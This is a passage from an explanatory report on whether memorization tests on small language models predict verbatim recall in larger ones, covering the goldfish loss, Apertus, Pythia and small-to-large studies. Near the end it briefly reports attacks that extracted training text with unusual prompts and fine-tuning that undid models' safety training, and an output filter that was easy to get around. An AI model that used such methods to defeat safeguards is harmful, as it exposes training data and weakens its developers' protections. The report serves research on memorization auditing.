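For books, a negative result from a smaller model can be especially weak evidence that a larger model hasn't memorized the text, as the Llama 2 results for *The Great Gatsby* showed. Memorization also varied greatly from book to book in the study of about 200 books, so a publisher can't infer much about one novel from tests of another. If a small model does reproduce a chapter, that is a good reason to test a larger model in the same family on it.

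### Mitigations tried on small models

Researchers often test a mitigation by training small models with and without it. This comparison estimates the mitigation's effect, which usually carries over to larger models better than a result for one passage does. But a safety limit may not carry over, because larger models need fewer copies of a text to memorize it. A number of copies that is safe in a small model may be unsafe in a larger one.

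Researchers have tested the goldfish loss, a method for reducing memorization, on both small and large models. Training normally teaches a model to predict every token of a text, but the goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the loss calculation, so the model isn't trained to predict them in that passage. When it later generates the passage, it has to guess those tokens, and a wrong guess can make the rest of its output diverge from the original.

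The omitted tokens must be the same each time a passage recurs, or the model could learn from one copy what was left out of another. The method therefore chooses them with a hash, a function that turns the preceding tokens into a number. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024), which introduced the method, offers no guarantees but reports that it can resist memorization even when a model trains on a document 100 times.

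In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested the goldfish loss on small models before using it at full scale and measuring memorization in the large model. They trained the test models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on 83 billion tokens, including book passages from Project Gutenberg repeated up to 128 times. They then trained the two released Apertus models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. Both the trials and the final runs excluded about 2% of tokens from the loss.

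The researchers measured recall with Rouge-L. This metric finds the longest series of tokens that two texts share in the same order, even if other tokens come between them, and divides the length of that series by the length of the original. A score of 1 means the whole original appears in order. Unrelated Gutenberg passages score about 0.18.

*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that in the small-scale trials, the ordinary 8B model scored above 0.95 on most test passages after 128 exposures, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4. The 8B goldfish model still memorized slightly more at the highest repetition counts, so a larger model might memorize even more.

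On average, the 70B Apertus model scored only slightly higher on passages it had seen 128 times (0.188) than on passages it had never seen (0.178). Greedy decoding often made the model repeat itself, which can lower the score whether or not it has memorized the passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random sampling, which produced more varied text, and the scores were 0.180 and 0.175.

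The released suite has no model trained with the ordinary loss for comparison. The goldfish loss may be the main reason for the low memorization, but training on 15 trillion tokens would also have diluted the repeated passages. *Democratizing AI* offers more direct evidence at this scale, because its researchers trained the same large Llama models with and without the goldfish loss. The goldfish loss reduced memorization to about the level of the control articles, but they used a much stronger version, which omits about half of the tokens.

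Apertus also had some failures that the averages don't show. Of 10,672 Gutenberg passages, 22 had a Rouge-L score of at least 0.7. All came from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution, which also appear many times in the web data.

The web copies often had different line breaks or spacing. Even one extra token changes the hash, so the goldfish loss omitted different tokens from different copies, and the model could learn the complete text by combining them. The small-scale trials were unlikely to reveal this problem, because only 0.34% of the 13-token runs in the test passages also occurred in the web text. A small-model test of the goldfish loss should include near-copies of the test passages, because it may otherwise miss this failure.

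Findings about training order may not carry over either. Lesci and colleagues found that Pythia models retained the most recent training text best. In Apertus, the most strongly memorized passages came from the first 9 trillion tokens, not the next 3 trillion. Hernández-Cano and colleagues caution that the two sets of passages may differ in complexity.

### Why small and large models can agree about training data

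The strongest evidence for small-model tests comes from *Small-to-Large Generalization*, in which Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry trained models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets and measured their loss on six collections of test text. They wanted to know whether the datasets that gave small models a low loss also did so for the largest models.

For the most part, the results of 57-million-parameter models correlated closely with those of the largest models, which took 175 times as much compute to train. On some tasks, the correlation held even when the small models answered no better than chance. The 40-million-parameter models, trained with 1/370 of the compute used for the largest, were less reliable on two collections of questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

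The correlation also often held for single test items, though less consistently on SQuAD than on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings. This is compatible with the Pythia results because the two studies make different comparisons. Khaddaj and colleagues changed the training data and tracked the loss on the same test text, while Biderman and colleagues trained every model on the same data and checked which of its sequences each model could reproduce exactly.

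A correlation measures whether two models respond to a change in the same way, even if one has a much lower loss throughout. The following invented example shows the loss on a 32-token passage for models trained with different numbers of copies:

| Copies in the training data | Small model's loss | Large model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The large model's loss is always 0.99 lower, so the two models' losses are perfectly correlated. With ten copies, the large model gives the whole passage a probability of e^(−32 × 0.01), or 73%, and will reproduce it under greedy decoding. The small model gives it a probability of e^(−32), about 1 in 79 trillion, and will almost certainly fail the test. The engineer could learn from the small model exactly how much the extra copies lower the loss, and still wrongly conclude that the large model won't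 memorize the passage.

An experiment on image classifiers in the same paper shows another limit. The researchers estimated how much each training image influenced a model's predictions, then used the estimates to predict how the model's loss would change if it were trained on different subsets of the data. For ImageNet, a large image collection, estimates from models up to 1,000 times smaller worked nearly as well as those from the largest model. The average correlation with the actual results fell only from 0.21 to 0.19. But even the largest model's estimates predicted the changes poorly, partly because training is random.

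None of these experiments measured verbatim recall, and the largest language model tested had only 760 million parameters. The results support using small models to compare training datasets or mitigations, and perhaps to study how a passage's loss changes as more copies of it are added to the training data. They don't show that a larger model won't recite a passage just because a small model can't.

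### From Pythia to current models

The central Pythia test stops at 12 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens. The 70B Apertus model has about six times as many parameters and was trained on 50 times as many tokens, using more than 300 times as much compute. Llama 3.1 405B has 34 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model. More parameters tend to increase memorization, while more data tends to reduce it, so the Pythia recall figures can't simply be extended to models this large.

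Deployed models also go through further training that can hide what they have memorized, so a chat model that refuses to recite a passage may still have memorized it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues cite earlier attacks that recovered memorized text despite this training. One used unusual prompts to extract training text from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Another fine-tuned GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat on a small dataset, which undid their safety training and revealed thousands of training examples.

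A developer therefore has to test the target model itself before release, including versions without output filters. Running 10,000 sequences of 64 tokens through the trained model takes less than a millionth of the compute needed to train it on 300 billion tokens. Repeating the test with different starting points and looser matching would take more, but still a tiny fraction of the compute used in training.

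Outsiders usually can't run the same audit because most developers of open-weight models don't release their training data. Without that data, an auditor can test whether a model memorized a known book, but not a private record that they don't know is in the training set.

Testing the finished model also leaves the developer with fewer ways to fix a problem. Biderman and colleagues describe an output filter that blocked all verbatim recitation but was easy to get around. Unlearning methods try to remove particular training examples from a finished model, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that the developer must know which examples to remove and that the process can harm performance.
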